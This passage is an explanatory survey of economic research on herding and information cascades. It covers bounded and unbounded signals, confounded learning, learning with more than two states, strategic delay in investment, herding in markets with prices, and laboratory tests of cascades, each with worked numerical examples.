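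In the unbounded example, each visit to a restaurant adds 2 to the odds that it is the better one. If the first ten diners all go to the Harbour, the odds are 21 to 1 that it is better. If the first thousand do, the odds are 2,001 to 1. In both cases, if the next diner goes to the Lantern, the odds become slightly more than 2 to 1 that the Lantern is better, because everybody knows that only an extremely strong signal could have sent her there.

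Even when the Lantern is better, the first ten diners all go to the Harbour about 3 per cent of the time, and the first thousand do so about once in 3,000 times. This chance falls to zero as the number of diners grows, so someone is sure to break the wrong herd eventually, though it can take a very long time. Overturning also explains why a herd must form. If contrary choices never stopped, x would keep jumping back above 1 and could not settle.

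One dissenter can overturn a long herd here because diners trust one another to choose sensibly. Smith and Sørensen doubted that this would really happen with a herd of a million, so they added people who always choose the same action whatever they know. Suppose that a tenth of diners always go to the Harbour and another tenth always go to the Lantern. In the unbounded example, ten visits to the Harbour now bring the odds to about 18 to 1 in its favour, and one visit to the Lantern then lowers them only to about 10 to 1, because the visitor may well be one of those who always go there. The cascade set doesn't change, and with unbounded signals the diners still learn which restaurant is better.

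### Herds without cascades

The farmers in the 1992 example herd because a cascade has begun and their signals no longer affect their choices. In the unbounded example a cascade never begins. If the Harbour is better and everyone so far has gone there, the chance that the mth diner goes to the Lantern is 1/(4m²), which is a quarter for the first diner, a sixteenth for the second and one in 400 for the tenth. This chance is never zero, but it falls so fast that, with probability 2/π (about 64 per cent), every diner in the endless line goes to the Harbour.

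The bounded example has no cascade either. With successive visits to the Harbour, x falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.60 and 0.55, approaching ½ but never reaching it. Every diner could still receive a signal that sends her to the Lantern, yet after some point nobody goes there. In an early version of the article, Smith and Sørensen (1996) already listed among their main results that herds must arise while cascades may never do so.

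Whether a cascade can start depends on how signals of different strengths are distributed. Suppose private beliefs still lie between 1/3 and 2/3, but most are near the two ends and hardly any near the middle (a density of 324(p − ½)², averaged over the two states). Two visits to the Harbour then take x from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.47, past the edge at ½, so from the third diner on everyone goes to the Harbour whatever their own signal. Signals that come in only a few strengths, such as the farmers', also take x past the edge. Smith and Sørensen found that this cannot happen if, roughly, the distribution of the log odds from a single signal has one peak and tails that thin out at least exponentially. Normal and uniform signals meet this condition. They therefore regard cascades as the exception, which economists took for the rule because the easiest models to solve produce them.

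### When people want different things

So far everyone would choose the same restaurant if they knew the state. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* also covers people whose interests are opposed. In its example, drivers in Texas come to a fork with a high road and a low road. In state H the high road is right for Houston and the low road for Dallas, and in state L it is the other way round. Seventy per cent of drivers are going to Houston and the rest to Dallas. Each driver has a private signal and can see which road earlier drivers took, but not where they were going.

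If everyone knew the state, 70 per cent of drivers would take the high road in state H and 30 per cent in state L. The drivers could then settle into two herds, one for each destination. But at some public belief between certainty of H and certainty of L, the share taking the high road may be the same in both states. Drivers then learn nothing about the state from the traffic, so the public belief doesn't change and the next drivers face the same situation. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*.

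The numbers can be worked out for one of their signal distributions. The signal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 in state H and tends to be lower in state L, where its density at s is 3/2 − s. Suppose that the right road is worth 1 to a Houston driver in either state, and to a Dallas driver 2 in state H and 1 in state L. When the public probability of H is 3/8, this happens:

| Share who take the low road | State H | State L |
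|---|---|---|
| Houston drivers | 90% | 94.5% |
| Dallas drivers | 70% | 59.5% |
| All drivers | 84% | 84% |

Both groups still respond to their own signals, but their responses cancel in the total. By the martingale argument, drivers who start from even odds end up at this belief with probability one third in state H and five ninths in state L. Otherwise they settle into the two herds that suit state H, so they never learn the state when it is L.

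If the public belief comes close enough to a confounded belief, it has a positive chance of converging there. A confounded belief can exist even with unbounded signals if there are two actions and tastes are sufficiently opposed. With three or more actions and unbounded signals, one would exist only by coincidence.

Differences in taste don't prevent people from learning the state when they agree about what counts as good news. In *Social learning with private and common values*, by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, each person's payoff depends on the state and on a random private liking for one option or another. Under weak conditions, choices always end up revealing the state. They stay informative because somebody is always close enough to indifference for a signal to change her choice.

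### More than two states

With two states, evidence against one is evidence for the other, but with more than two, a signal may rule out some states without giving much evidence about which of the rest is true. Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *A General Analysis of Sequential Social Learning*, proved that people are certain to learn the right action whatever their preferences if and only if signals are *totally unbounded*, meaning that a single signal can bring someone arbitrarily close to certainty for or against any event.

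Ordinary signals can fail this test. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3, and each signal is the state plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A very low signal makes state 1 practically certain, and a very high one does the same for state 3. But the strongest evidence for state 2 is a signal of exactly 2, and someone who started with equal probabilities would then give state 2 a probability of only 45 per cent.

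*Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of how this can trap people. Investors decide in turn whether to buy a share that is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. Buying gains 1 if the share is undervalued, because the price will recover, or overvalued, because the investor can ride the bubble. It loses 1 if the share is fairly valued. Not buying gains nothing. An investor should therefore buy unless the share is more than 50 per cent likely to be fairly valued. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, no signal can raise the probability of fair value above 45 per cent, so everyone buys and nobody learns anything from the others' choices.

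Now suppose that buying pays only if the share is undervalued and loses 1 otherwise. A low enough signal always persuades an investor to buy, and a high enough one not to, so the line can't get stuck on the wrong action. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) identified the property that separates the two cases, which they call *excludability*. It holds if, for any two actions, a single signal can make someone arbitrarily sure that one is better than the other, whatever she believed before, as long as she had ruled nothing out. Normal signals can tell state 1 apart from states 2 and 3 taken together, as the new payoffs require, but they can't tell state 2 apart from states 1 and 3 taken together, as the original payoffs require.

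Excludability is enough for learning because a signal only has to move someone off a wrong action, not show her the right one. Suppose that people earn 1 for naming the state correctly and nothing otherwise. The true state is 2, but the public belief gives it a probability of only 2 per cent and puts 49 per cent on each of states 1 and 3. No normally distributed signal can raise the probability of state 2 above about 3 per cent, so the next person won't name it. But she will name state 1 after a low signal and state 3 after a high one, so her answer is still informative. Later answers like hers move the public belief towards state 2.

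Kartik and colleagues also found a large and familiar class of cases that satisfy excludability. Suppose the states have a natural order and people's preference between any two actions switches at most once as the state rises. Excludability then holds if signals can make someone almost sure that the state is at least, or at most, any given value, as normally distributed signals can. If excludability fails and the number of states is finite, people can herd on the wrong action for some pair of actions and some prior.

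### A third action, and the importance of the prior

Chen shows that this converse has two gaps. Suppose the investors with the original payoffs can also sell a small amount of the share, gaining 2 if it is overvalued and losing 2 otherwise. Excludability still fails, because the comparison between buying and not buying is unchanged. But with equal prior probabilities, the first investor now sells after any signal above about 3.0. Such a signal occurs 50 per cent of the time if the share is overvalued, 16 per cent if it is fairly valued and 2 per cent if it is undervalued. Her choice is informative again, and Chen proves that the investors learn the right action from every prior.

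The relevant condition is a weaker one that Chen calls *escapability*. For each action, signals must be able to provide arbitrarily strong evidence that the action is a mistake, but they need not show which alternative is better. When investors can only buy or not, buying is a mistake only in state 2, and no signal strongly favours state 2 over states 1 and 3 together. When they can also sell, buying is a mistake in states 2 and 3, and a very high signal is overwhelming evidence that the state is 2 or 3.

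If escapability fails, there is some prior from which people can herd wrongly. Chen's pairwise version of the condition compares one state in which the action is a mistake with one in which it is best. If the pairwise version fails, people can herd wrongly from every prior that gives each state positive probability. It fails for the three-action investors if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail thins out only exponentially. A signal can then be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, so a strong enough belief in state 1 keeps everybody buying.

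Between these cases, the outcome can depend on the prior. Kartik and colleagues had conjectured that it couldn't, at least with two actions, but Chen gives a counterexample. Buying is again right in states 1 and 3 and wrong in state 2. Each signal has a side, left or right, and a size z. A left signal is z times as likely in state 1 as in state 2, and equally likely in states 2 and 3. A right signal is z times as likely in state 3 as in state 2, and equally likely in states 1 and 2. A left signal with a small z is therefore strong evidence for state 2 over state 1, but no evidence for state 2 over state 3. If states 1 and 3 are each at least as likely as state 2, everyone buys whatever their signal.

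Suppose first that the prior probabilities of the three states are 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14, so that states 1 and 3 each start out 3/8 as likely as state 2. Each purchase halves the gap between the ratio and 1, taking it to 11/16, then 27/32, and so on. The public belief gradually approaches the point at which signals stop mattering. If the share is in fact fairly valued, there is about an 8 per cent chance that every investor buys.

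If the prior is instead 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the investors learn whether to buy. After two purchases, state 1 is 1.02 times as likely as state 2, while state 3 is 0.72 times as likely. From then on, only a small left signal can stop anyone from buying. Such signals are equally common in states 2 and 3, so further purchases leave the 0.72 unchanged and only raise the odds of state 1. Because state 3 stays less likely than state 2, a small enough left signal will always stop an investor from buying, and in state 2 somebody eventually gets one. Chen proves that the same holds for almost every prior that doesn't start the investors in a cascade. To learn whether to buy, these investors have to find out whether the state is 1 or 3, even though buying is equally good in both.

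In Chen's example, an arbitrarily small change to the signals in one direction makes wrong herds possible from every prior that rules out no state. The same is true if the investors, who can only buy or not, have normally distributed signals. If the states are ordered, higher signals favour higher states, each state has one best action, and each of the finitely many actions is best over an unbroken range of states, then the prior doesn't matter and escapability alone decides whether people learn. Chen's example doesn't meet these conditions because buying is right in the lowest and highest states but wrong in between. For such cases, it isn't yet known in general which priors lead to learning and which can lead to a wrong herd.

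## From 1994: choosing when to act, and markets with prices

During the 1990s, economists dropped two assumptions of the 1992 models, that people act in a fixed order and that the price is fixed. Herding took a different form in each case.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

In 1993, the American economy was recovering shakily from a recession, and businesses were looking for signs that others had started to spend. Chamley (2020), in *Notes on Information and Coordination*, recalls that some people counted the passengers in first class, and others weighed newspapers to judge how much advertising they carried. If every firm waits for such signs before spending, none will appear.

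Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, modeled this as a game. Some firms have a chance to invest, and those firms take this as a sign that conditions are good. Each can invest now or wait and watch the others. One firm's investment does not affect another's profits, so the only reason to wait is to learn.

Suppose there are two firms. Both have a promising project if demand is about to recover, but only one does if it isn't. Neither firm can see whether the other has a project. A project costs ½ and pays 1 if demand recovers and 0 if not. An outsider puts the chance of a recovery at 3/7. A firm with a project puts it at 3/5, because it was certain to have a project if demand was about to recover and had only a ½ chance of having one otherwise. Investing at once therefore earns the firm 0.1 on average. A profit made one period later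 is worth 0.9 times as much.

Let λ be the probability that a firm with a project invests at once. A firm that waits sees the other invest with probability 0.6λ. It then knows that demand is recovering, and invests for a profit of ½. If it sees nothing, it gives up, for reasons that will appear in a moment. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × 0.6λ × 0.5 = 0.27λ.

A firm that was sure the other would invest at once would rather wait, since 0.27 is more than 0.1. If it was sure the other would hold back, it would learn nothing by waiting and would rather invest. In the only symmetric equilibrium (a plan that neither firm wants to abandon while the other follows it), the two choices are equally good, so 0.27λ = 0.1 and λ is 0.37. If neither firm invests at once, the odds of a recovery fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.63 = 0.94, and investing no longer looks worthwhile.

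If demand is recovering, both firms hold back with probability 0.63², or 40 per cent, and each then drops a project that would have earned ½. Being able to watch each other gains them nothing, because each still expects to earn 0.1. If they agreed in advance that firm A would go first, A would still expect 0.1, but B would wait, copy A and expect 0.27.

The general model has the same structure. If V is the expected profit from investing now, δ the discount factor and W(λ) the expected profit from watching for one period before deciding, firms that are neither certain to invest nor certain to hold back choose λ so that

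V = δ × W(λ).

W rises with λ because the number of investors reveals more when more of those who could invest do so. Ohio State University's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, lecture notes on the article, points out that the loss from delay always equals the gain from watching, as it does for the two firms.

Both firms would invest immediately if they were impatient enough to value next period's profit at less than a third of today's. Chamley and Gale found that a long gap between decisions has the same effect and makes an investment collapse impossible, while with very short gaps the game ends almost immediately and investment can collapse.

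### Why more firms don't help

In an exercise by Chamley, adding firms does not make it more likely that one of them goes first. All N firms have a project if demand is recovering, and only one does otherwise. A waiting firm cares only whether at least one other firm invests. If each firm with a project still puts the chance of a recovery at 60 per cent, the probability that at least one other firm invests in a recovery has to stay at 37 per cent however many firms there are, so each firm becomes less willing to go first as their number grows.

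| Firms with a project in a recovery | Chance that each invests at once | Average number that do | Chance that none ever does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 0.74 | 40% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.47% | 0.47 | 63% |

Nearly two times in three, no firm ever invests, even though there are a hundred firms and all would profit. The rest of the time, one or more firms go first and all the others follow a period later. Chamley and Gale's larger model similarly has a quiet period that ends in either a surge or a collapse. When there are many patient firms, they almost never invest in bad conditions, but they can easily fail to invest in good ones.

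These firms all hold the same belief. Chamley shows that when beliefs differ, more optimistic people invest earlier, and a group may have more than one equilibrium. In one, only the most optimistic invest at first, and everyone else learns a good deal from how many did. In another, nearly everyone rushes to invest, so waiting teaches people little, which makes rushing sensible. In one of his numerical examples, the first period of the cautious equilibrium shifts beliefs more than 80 times as much as the first period of the rush.

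In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, Çelen and Hyndman (2012) gave pairs of subjects three stages to choose between a safe option, which they could later give up, and a risky one, which they couldn't. Subjects delayed, as the theory predicts.

### When waiting leads to the right answer

A firm in Chamley and Gale's model can only invest or hold back, so an investment collapse looks the same as firms waiting. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing* (Hauser, Murto and Välimäki, 2023), people choose between two actions, such as two restaurants, at any time. Signals are bounded, so if people acted in a fixed order, they could herd permanently on the wrong action.

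One equilibrium is a rush. Somebody with a strong signal eventually chooses, and everyone else copies at once. Decisions are fast and often wrong.

The other equilibrium is much more accurate. People with the strongest signals choose one at a time, at random moments, while the rest wait. Each choice sets off a quick wave of others. Either nearly everyone ends up taking the same action, which is very probably the right one, or the wave stops with beliefs back at even odds and most people still waiting. As the group grows, the chance that almost everyone chooses correctly approaches one.

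The delay reduces what they gain from this. Suppose that the strongest signal is right 70 per cent of the time and that the right choice is worth 1. Someone with that signal can choose now and expect 0.7, or wait and be certain. In this equilibrium the two must be equally good, so certainty must arrive late enough to be worth only 0.7 today. If people discount the future at 10 per cent a year, the average wait is 4.3 years. Someone whose signal is right only 55 per cent of the time also expects 0.7 by waiting, so people with weaker signals gain from the others, while those with the strongest signals gain nothing. *Delay and information aggregation in stopping games with private information* (Murto and Välimäki, 2013) studies investors trying to learn the best moment to invest, and there too beliefs converge to the truth.

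### A price that follows the evidence

In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998), Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky let the price respond to each trade. They used a standard model in which traders arrive one at a time and deal with a market maker, a dealer who quotes one price for buying and another for selling. Competition between dealers leaves them no profit on average.

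Suppose that a share will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances. Half the traders have a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The other half, called noise traders, buy or sell at random for reasons of their own, such as needing cash. A purchase then has probability

½ × 0.7 + ½ × ½ = 0.6 if the share is good, and

½ × 0.3 + ½ × ½ = 0.4 if it is bad.

Someone who sees only that a purchase has taken place should therefore value the share at 0.6, so the dealer sells at that price. By the same reasoning, the dealer buys at 0.4. A trader with a good signal values the share at 0.7 and buys, and one with a bad signal values it at 0.3 and sells. On average, the dealer loses 0.1 to each informed trader and makes 0.1 from each noise trader, and so breaks even.

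Each purchase multiplies the odds that the share is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the dealer's prices follow.

| Purchases so far, with no sales | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Dealer buys at | Dealer sells at | Value to a trader with a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

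If the price had stayed at ½, a trader with a bad signal would value the share at 0.59 after three purchases and buy it, starting a cascade. But the dealer now offers 0.69 for it, so she sells. A trader with a bad signal sells after any history, because a sale may come from a noise trader and is therefore weaker evidence against the share than a bad signal is. This keeps the dealer's buying price above what she thinks the share is worth. Informed traders therefore keep using their signals, and the price converges to the true value.

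The gap between a trader's own valuation and the price shrinks as the price nears 0 or 1. In the table, a buyer's expected gain falls from 0.10 to 0.02 after six purchases. Other considerations can then outweigh that gain. Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, mention a model by In Ho Lee in which trading costs keep traders out of the market for a time, and one by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino in which traders also have private reasons for holding the share. In the second model, learning stops and a cascade begins.

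### When traders know something that the dealer doesn't

Avery and Zemsky also showed that herding can return without such costs or motives when the dealer does not know whether anything has happened to the company. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance of news. If there is news, the share is worth 1 or 0 with equal chances, and half the traders have 70 per cent signals, as before. If there is no news, the share is worth ½ and everyone is a noise trader. Traders with signals therefore know that there is news.

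After three purchases in a row, a trader with a bad signal values the share at 0.59, as in the table. The dealer thinks the purchases were probably random and asks only 0.54, so she buys against her own signal. Every informed trader now buys, so further purchases are no longer evidence of whether the news is good or bad. They are still evidence that there is news, because random trading would produce more sales, and so the price keeps rising. Once the dealer will pay more than 0.59, traders with bad signals go back to selling.

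Because this behaviour ends, it is not a herd in the sense used for the diners and farmers. In work on financial markets, herding usually means that someone who would have sold at the outset buys because the price has risen, or the reverse. Park and Sabourian showed that, with three possible values, a trader can herd only if the signal is *U-shaped*, meaning that it is more likely when the value is highest or lowest than when it is in the middle. If such a signal exists and there are enough noise traders, herding happens with positive probability. A bad signal about the company in the news example is U-shaped, since its probability is 0.7 if the share is worth 0, zero if it is worth ½, and 0.3 if it is worth 1.

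Park and Sabourian's example is a financial firm whose competitor, a bank, has just failed. The firm may collapse as well, carry on unaffected, or win the bank's customers. Suppose these cases are equally likely and make its shares worth 0, 1 and 2, and that an investor has a signal that occurs with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. She values the shares at 0.9 when the price is 1, so she sells. Then a long run of purchases all but rules out collapse, and the price rises to about 1.5. She now thinks the firm is four times as likely to win the customers as to be unaffected, so she values the shares at about 1.8 and buys. A signal that is most likely in the middle case produces the opposite behaviour, *contrarianism*, in which people sell after a price rise and buy after a fall.

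When only two values are possible, neither can happen, because the price always lies between the valuations of people with good and bad signals. A third state is enough to change the outcome, as with the investors in Chen's examples.

Park and Sabourian dispute three lessons that economists had taken from Avery and Zemsky: that herding needs unusual information, that it is therefore rare, and that it hardly moves prices. U-shaped signals are compatible with the common assumption that higher signals are always better news, and prices can move a long way while people herd. Individual trades also move prices more than they would if informed traders never changed their behaviour in response to others. Herding reinforces itself as long as trades keep going the same way, whereas contrarian trades push the price back and so end the contrarianism. In both cases the price converges to the true value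 in the long run.

### Tests with prices

Cipriani and Guarino tested the simple case in the laboratory in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005). Subjects had private information about an asset's value and took turns either trading it with a market maker or declining to trade. The market maker changed the price after each trade. As the theory predicts, subjects seldom herded, and much less often than when the price was fixed. But some ignored their private information and chose not to trade, which the theory doesn't explain.

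Their later test, *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2014), fitted a model with uncertain news, like the one above, to real trades from 1995 in Ashland Inc., a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. On days with news, an average of 2 per cent of informed traders bought against their signals and 4 per cent sold against them, though on some days the proportion was above 10 per cent. The resulting pricing errors averaged 4 per cent of the share's expected value. These figures cover one company in one year. They also depend on the model being right about how informed traders behave, because nobody can observe the traders' signals directly.

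### Prices and free timing together

Chari and Kehoe (2002) argued in *On the Robustness of Herds* that prices stop herds only in models that make investors move in a fixed order. In their model, each investor owns a project and can start it at any time, sell it, or buy another. One investor receives a signal in each period, and everyone sees the trades.

Suppose a project costs 1 to start and pays 2.2 if the economy is strong and 0 if it is weak, with equal chances. Trades are as informative as in the share example, so the first purchase raises the chance of a strong economy to 60 per cent. Starting a project now gains 0.32 on average. If everyone waited for up to two more trades and started only after seeing another purchase, the average gain would be 0.35 before discounting. But someone who waits while all the others start sees no further informative trades and has only a small chance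 of receiving a signal herself. So everyone starts at once after a single purchase, and they are all wrong 40 per cent of the time.

The price doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to projects that change hands. Good news raises the price of somebody else's project, but starting one's own still costs 1. Chari and Kehoe were thinking of decisions such as moving capital into and out of emerging economies, where people both trade assets and make investments they can't easily undo. They used the same argument to show that herds can return when investors choose how much to invest, even though those amounts would reveal their signals if they acted in a fixed order.

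## From 1997: laboratory tests of cascades

Theories of herding are hard to test on records of ordinary choices because they depend on private signals, which usually only the person who has one can see. Suppose three farmers in a row adopt a new seed and the fourth rejects it. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues point out in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that this could still be rational. The second and third farmers may have copied the first, while the fourth got a signal against the seed, was left undecided, and followed the signal. If undecided people may go either way, any sequence of choices fits some set of signals. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives out the signals and can compare each choice with the one that Bayes' rule recommends.

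### Two urns and six guesses

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the adopt-or-reject model into a guessing game. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held one *a* and two *b*. A die roll determined which urn was used. Six students, in random order, each drew a ball privately, put it back and publicly guessed A or B. They earned $2 for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. After the sixth guess, the students learned which urn had been used. Each session had fifteen rounds.

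Each draw points to the correct urn with probability 2/3, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Once one urn leads by two guesses, all later students should ignore their own draws. If students follow their own draw when the evidence is evenly balanced, one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn.

Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made them possible, and some were on the wrong urn. Goeree and colleagues later counted 45 rounds in which a cascade was possible. A cascade started and lasted to the sixth guess in 64 per cent of them, and started but then broke in 27 per cent. Students whose draw contradicted a cascade guessed against it more than a quarter of the time, which a rational student would never do. Students whose draw matched the cascade guessed against it about 5 per cent of the time.

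### Counting or Bayes' rule

With these urns, a student who adds up the earlier guesses and her own draw and goes with the majority gets the same answer as she would with Bayes' rule. To distinguish the two methods, Anderson and Holt ran other sessions in which urn A held six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B held five *a* and two *b*. A *b* is then twice as likely to come from urn B, but an *a* is only 1.2 times as likely to come from urn A. A student who knows of two *a* draws and one *b* would choose A by counting, but the odds in favour of A are only 1.2 × 1.2 / 2 = 0.72, so she should choose B.

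Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, re-examined those sessions. Bayes' rule matched 79 per cent of all choices, and the rule "follow your own draw" matched 72 per cent. In 79 decisions, counting and Bayes' rule gave different answers. Students' choices matched Bayes' rule in 39 of these, about what chance would give, and matched their own draw in 52. Practice made little difference. In the sessions without extra public draws, 84 of 108 choices were right in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two. Even students whose choices matched Bayes' rule may have used a shortcut, such as checking whether the share of *b* draws was closer to one seventh or two sevenths.

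Huck and Oechssler also put a cascade problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayes' rule. Each of the 63 students got one of three versions and was told that all earlier people had chosen rationally, which removed any reason to distrust them. The prior probability of A was 49 per cent in every version.

| Earlier choices | Accuracy of earlier people's signals | Student's own signal | Right answer | Students who gave it |
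|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | *a*, 90% accurate | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 60% | *b*, 65% accurate | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 60% | *a*, 65% accurate | A | 16 of 21 |

Students did best on the last version because the right answer was also the one their own signal favoured. That version looks hardest, since the student must realise that only the first of the four choices reveals a signal. Across all versions, 29 answers were right and 45 followed the student's own signal. Nobody explained the first or second version correctly, and three students did so for the last. The right answer was only slightly more likely to be correct than the alternative, 51 per cent to 49 in the first version, so these mistakes would have mattered very little outside an exam. Still, the results show that few people work through the reasoning in the 1992 models, even with an incentive and some training.

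### Paying for a signal

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, measured how far people take that reasoning. Their subjects could buy a private signal at a small cost.

Suppose signals are right two times in three and the first person has bought one. The second person can copy her and be right two times in three. If he buys a signal instead, it will agree with her choice five times in nine, and the shared choice is then right 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise the two signals cancel and he is right half the time. His overall chance of being right is 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5, which is again two thirds, so the signal is worth nothing to him. The third person can work out that the second person only copied, and copy too, and in equilibrium only the first person buys a signal.

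The subjects bought far too many signals, although they bought fewer once a cascade was under way. Kübler and Weizsäcker then fitted a model with a separate error rate for each level of reasoning: how well people respond to their own information, how well they think others do, how well they think others think others do, and so on. Inferences became much noisier with each further level, and subjects seemed to use only short chains of reasoning. They also seemed to overestimate how often the people before them made mistakes.

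### Telling a herd from a cascade

A choice between two urns can't show whether a run of identical guesses is a cascade or only a herd that a strong enough signal could still break. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by asking subjects for a cutoff. Each subject received a random number between −10 and 10 as a signal and guessed whether the sum of everyone's signals was positive (action A) or negative (action B). Before seeing her signal, she named the lowest number at which she would choose A. Her signal still affects her choice unless this cutoff is −10 or 10, in which case she is in a cascade.

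A rational first subject should choose a cutoff of 0. If she takes action A, her signal averages 5, so the second should choose −5. If he also takes A, his signal averages 2.5, and the third subject's cutoff is −7.5. If subjects keep taking A, the next cutoffs are −8.75 and −9.375. The cutoff approaches −10 but never reaches it, so rational subjects herd but never enter a cascade, as in Smith and Sørensen's unbounded example. If the fourth subject takes B after three As, everyone knows that her signal was below −8.75, and the fifth subject's cutoff jumps to about +0.6. To explain how real subjects set their cutoffs, Çelen and Kariv had to fit a model that allowed for errors in earlier decisions.

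### Long lines

A line of six people is too short to show what happens after a cascade breaks. In experiments published in 2007, Goeree and colleagues had lines of 20 or 40 students at two Californian universities play the urn game, with signals that were right with probability 5/9 or 6/9. A right guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. The 1992 model predicts that nearly every line will enter one cascade and stay in it.

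| Accuracy of a signal | People in line | Lines | Lines with a cascade that never broke | Cascades per line | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Only 25 of the 322 lines behaved as predicted. In the others, cascades formed, broke and formed again. Eighty-four per cent of the people who broke a cascade had a signal against it, so the breaks carried information. After a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6 per cent of the time, while after a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21 per cent of the time. Wrong cascades were also shorter, averaging 5.5 against 8.3 for correct ones in the lines of 40 with the better signals. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones.

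Goeree and colleagues explain this with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people sometimes choose the worse option, do so less often when it would cost them more, and allow for everyone else doing the same. Someone who believes that A is right with probability π chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π))),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Suppose that the public belief in A is 80 per cent, signals are right two times in three, and λ = 5. A person with a signal for A believes 89 per cent and chooses B only 2 per cent of the time. One with a signal for B believes 67 per cent and chooses B 16 per cent of the time. Someone breaks the cascade with probability 6.6 per cent if A is right and 11.3 per cent if B is. A break therefore raises the odds of B by a factor of 1.7, and 84 per cent of breaks come from people with a contrary signal, which happens to be the share in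 the experiment.

Each person who goes along with the crowd also adds a little evidence, raising the odds of A by about 5 per cent. People in a line who make such errors therefore never stop learning, and Goeree and colleagues proved that the public belief converges to the truth. The formula alone doesn't fit the data perfectly, but the fit improved when the researchers also let people give too much weight to their own signal.

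### How much evidence people need before they follow others

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) measures that excess weight by pooling thirteen experiments of this kind. It groups decisions made in the same experiment, after the same earlier choices and with the same signal, and calculates how often the signal was wrong. That share is how often a person in the same situation could have expected to be right by going against the signal. Since it is based on what the earlier subjects did, it already allows for their mistakes.

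A rational person goes against her own signal as soon as the chance that this is correct passes 50 per cent. The subjects did so at least half the time only when that chance passed 68 per cent, or odds of about 2 to 1. At that threshold, someone whose own signal is right two times in three would need evidence from other people of more than 4 to 1 against it. When going against the signal was the better choice, subjects did so only 44 per cent of the time.

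*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on the pooled analysis, found that its method exaggerates the bias. Weizsäcker had estimated how accurate signals were from the signals actually drawn, although the experimenters had fixed their accuracy in advance. In four treatments, his estimates implied that even the first person in line, who had nobody to watch, would do better to go against her signal. This can't be true, and it led him to count subjects who sensibly followed their signals there as making a mistake. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the same method to imaginary players who make random errors but judge the evidence perfectly. These players also seemed to need a 56 to 66 per cent chance of success before they would follow others.

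They then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The turning point fell from 68 to 61 per cent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When going against their own signal paid better, subjects did so 60 per cent of the time and earned 87 per cent of the most they could have expected. When following it paid better, they did so 92 per cent of the time and earned 93 per cent. The bias is real, but it costs people much less than the first estimates suggested.

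### Why people trust their own signal

One possible reason is generosity, since following one's own signal helps the people who choose later. March and Ziegelmeyer tested this in *Altruistic Observational Learning* with two parallel lines of people. Later participants could see the choices made in one line but not in the other. When the gain from herding was fairly small, people in the observed line went against their own signal significantly less often than people in the unobserved line. Some people therefore accept a small loss to help those who choose after them.

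People may also differ in how much weight they give their own signals. March and Ziegelmeyer (2009), in *Behavioral Social Learning*, gave each person a private weight β, so that a signal with likelihood ratio 7/3 counts as (7/3)^β. In their example half the people have the correct weight of 1, and a sixth each have weights of 0, 2 and 3. Suppose signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the first two farmers adopt the new seed. The public odds that the seed is good are then 4.2, since the second farmer may have had a weight of 0 and simply copied the first. A third farmer with a bad signal and the correct weight still adopts, because 4.2 × 3/7 = 1.8. One with the same signal and a weight of 2 rejects, because 4.2 × (3/7)² = 0.77. The third choice is therefore informative, unlike in the 1992 model. If weights vary enough and everyone knows how they are distributed, bounded signals work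 like unbounded ones. When people know only how often each choice goes with each state, March and Ziegelmeyer found that a group can become extremely confident of the wrong answer.

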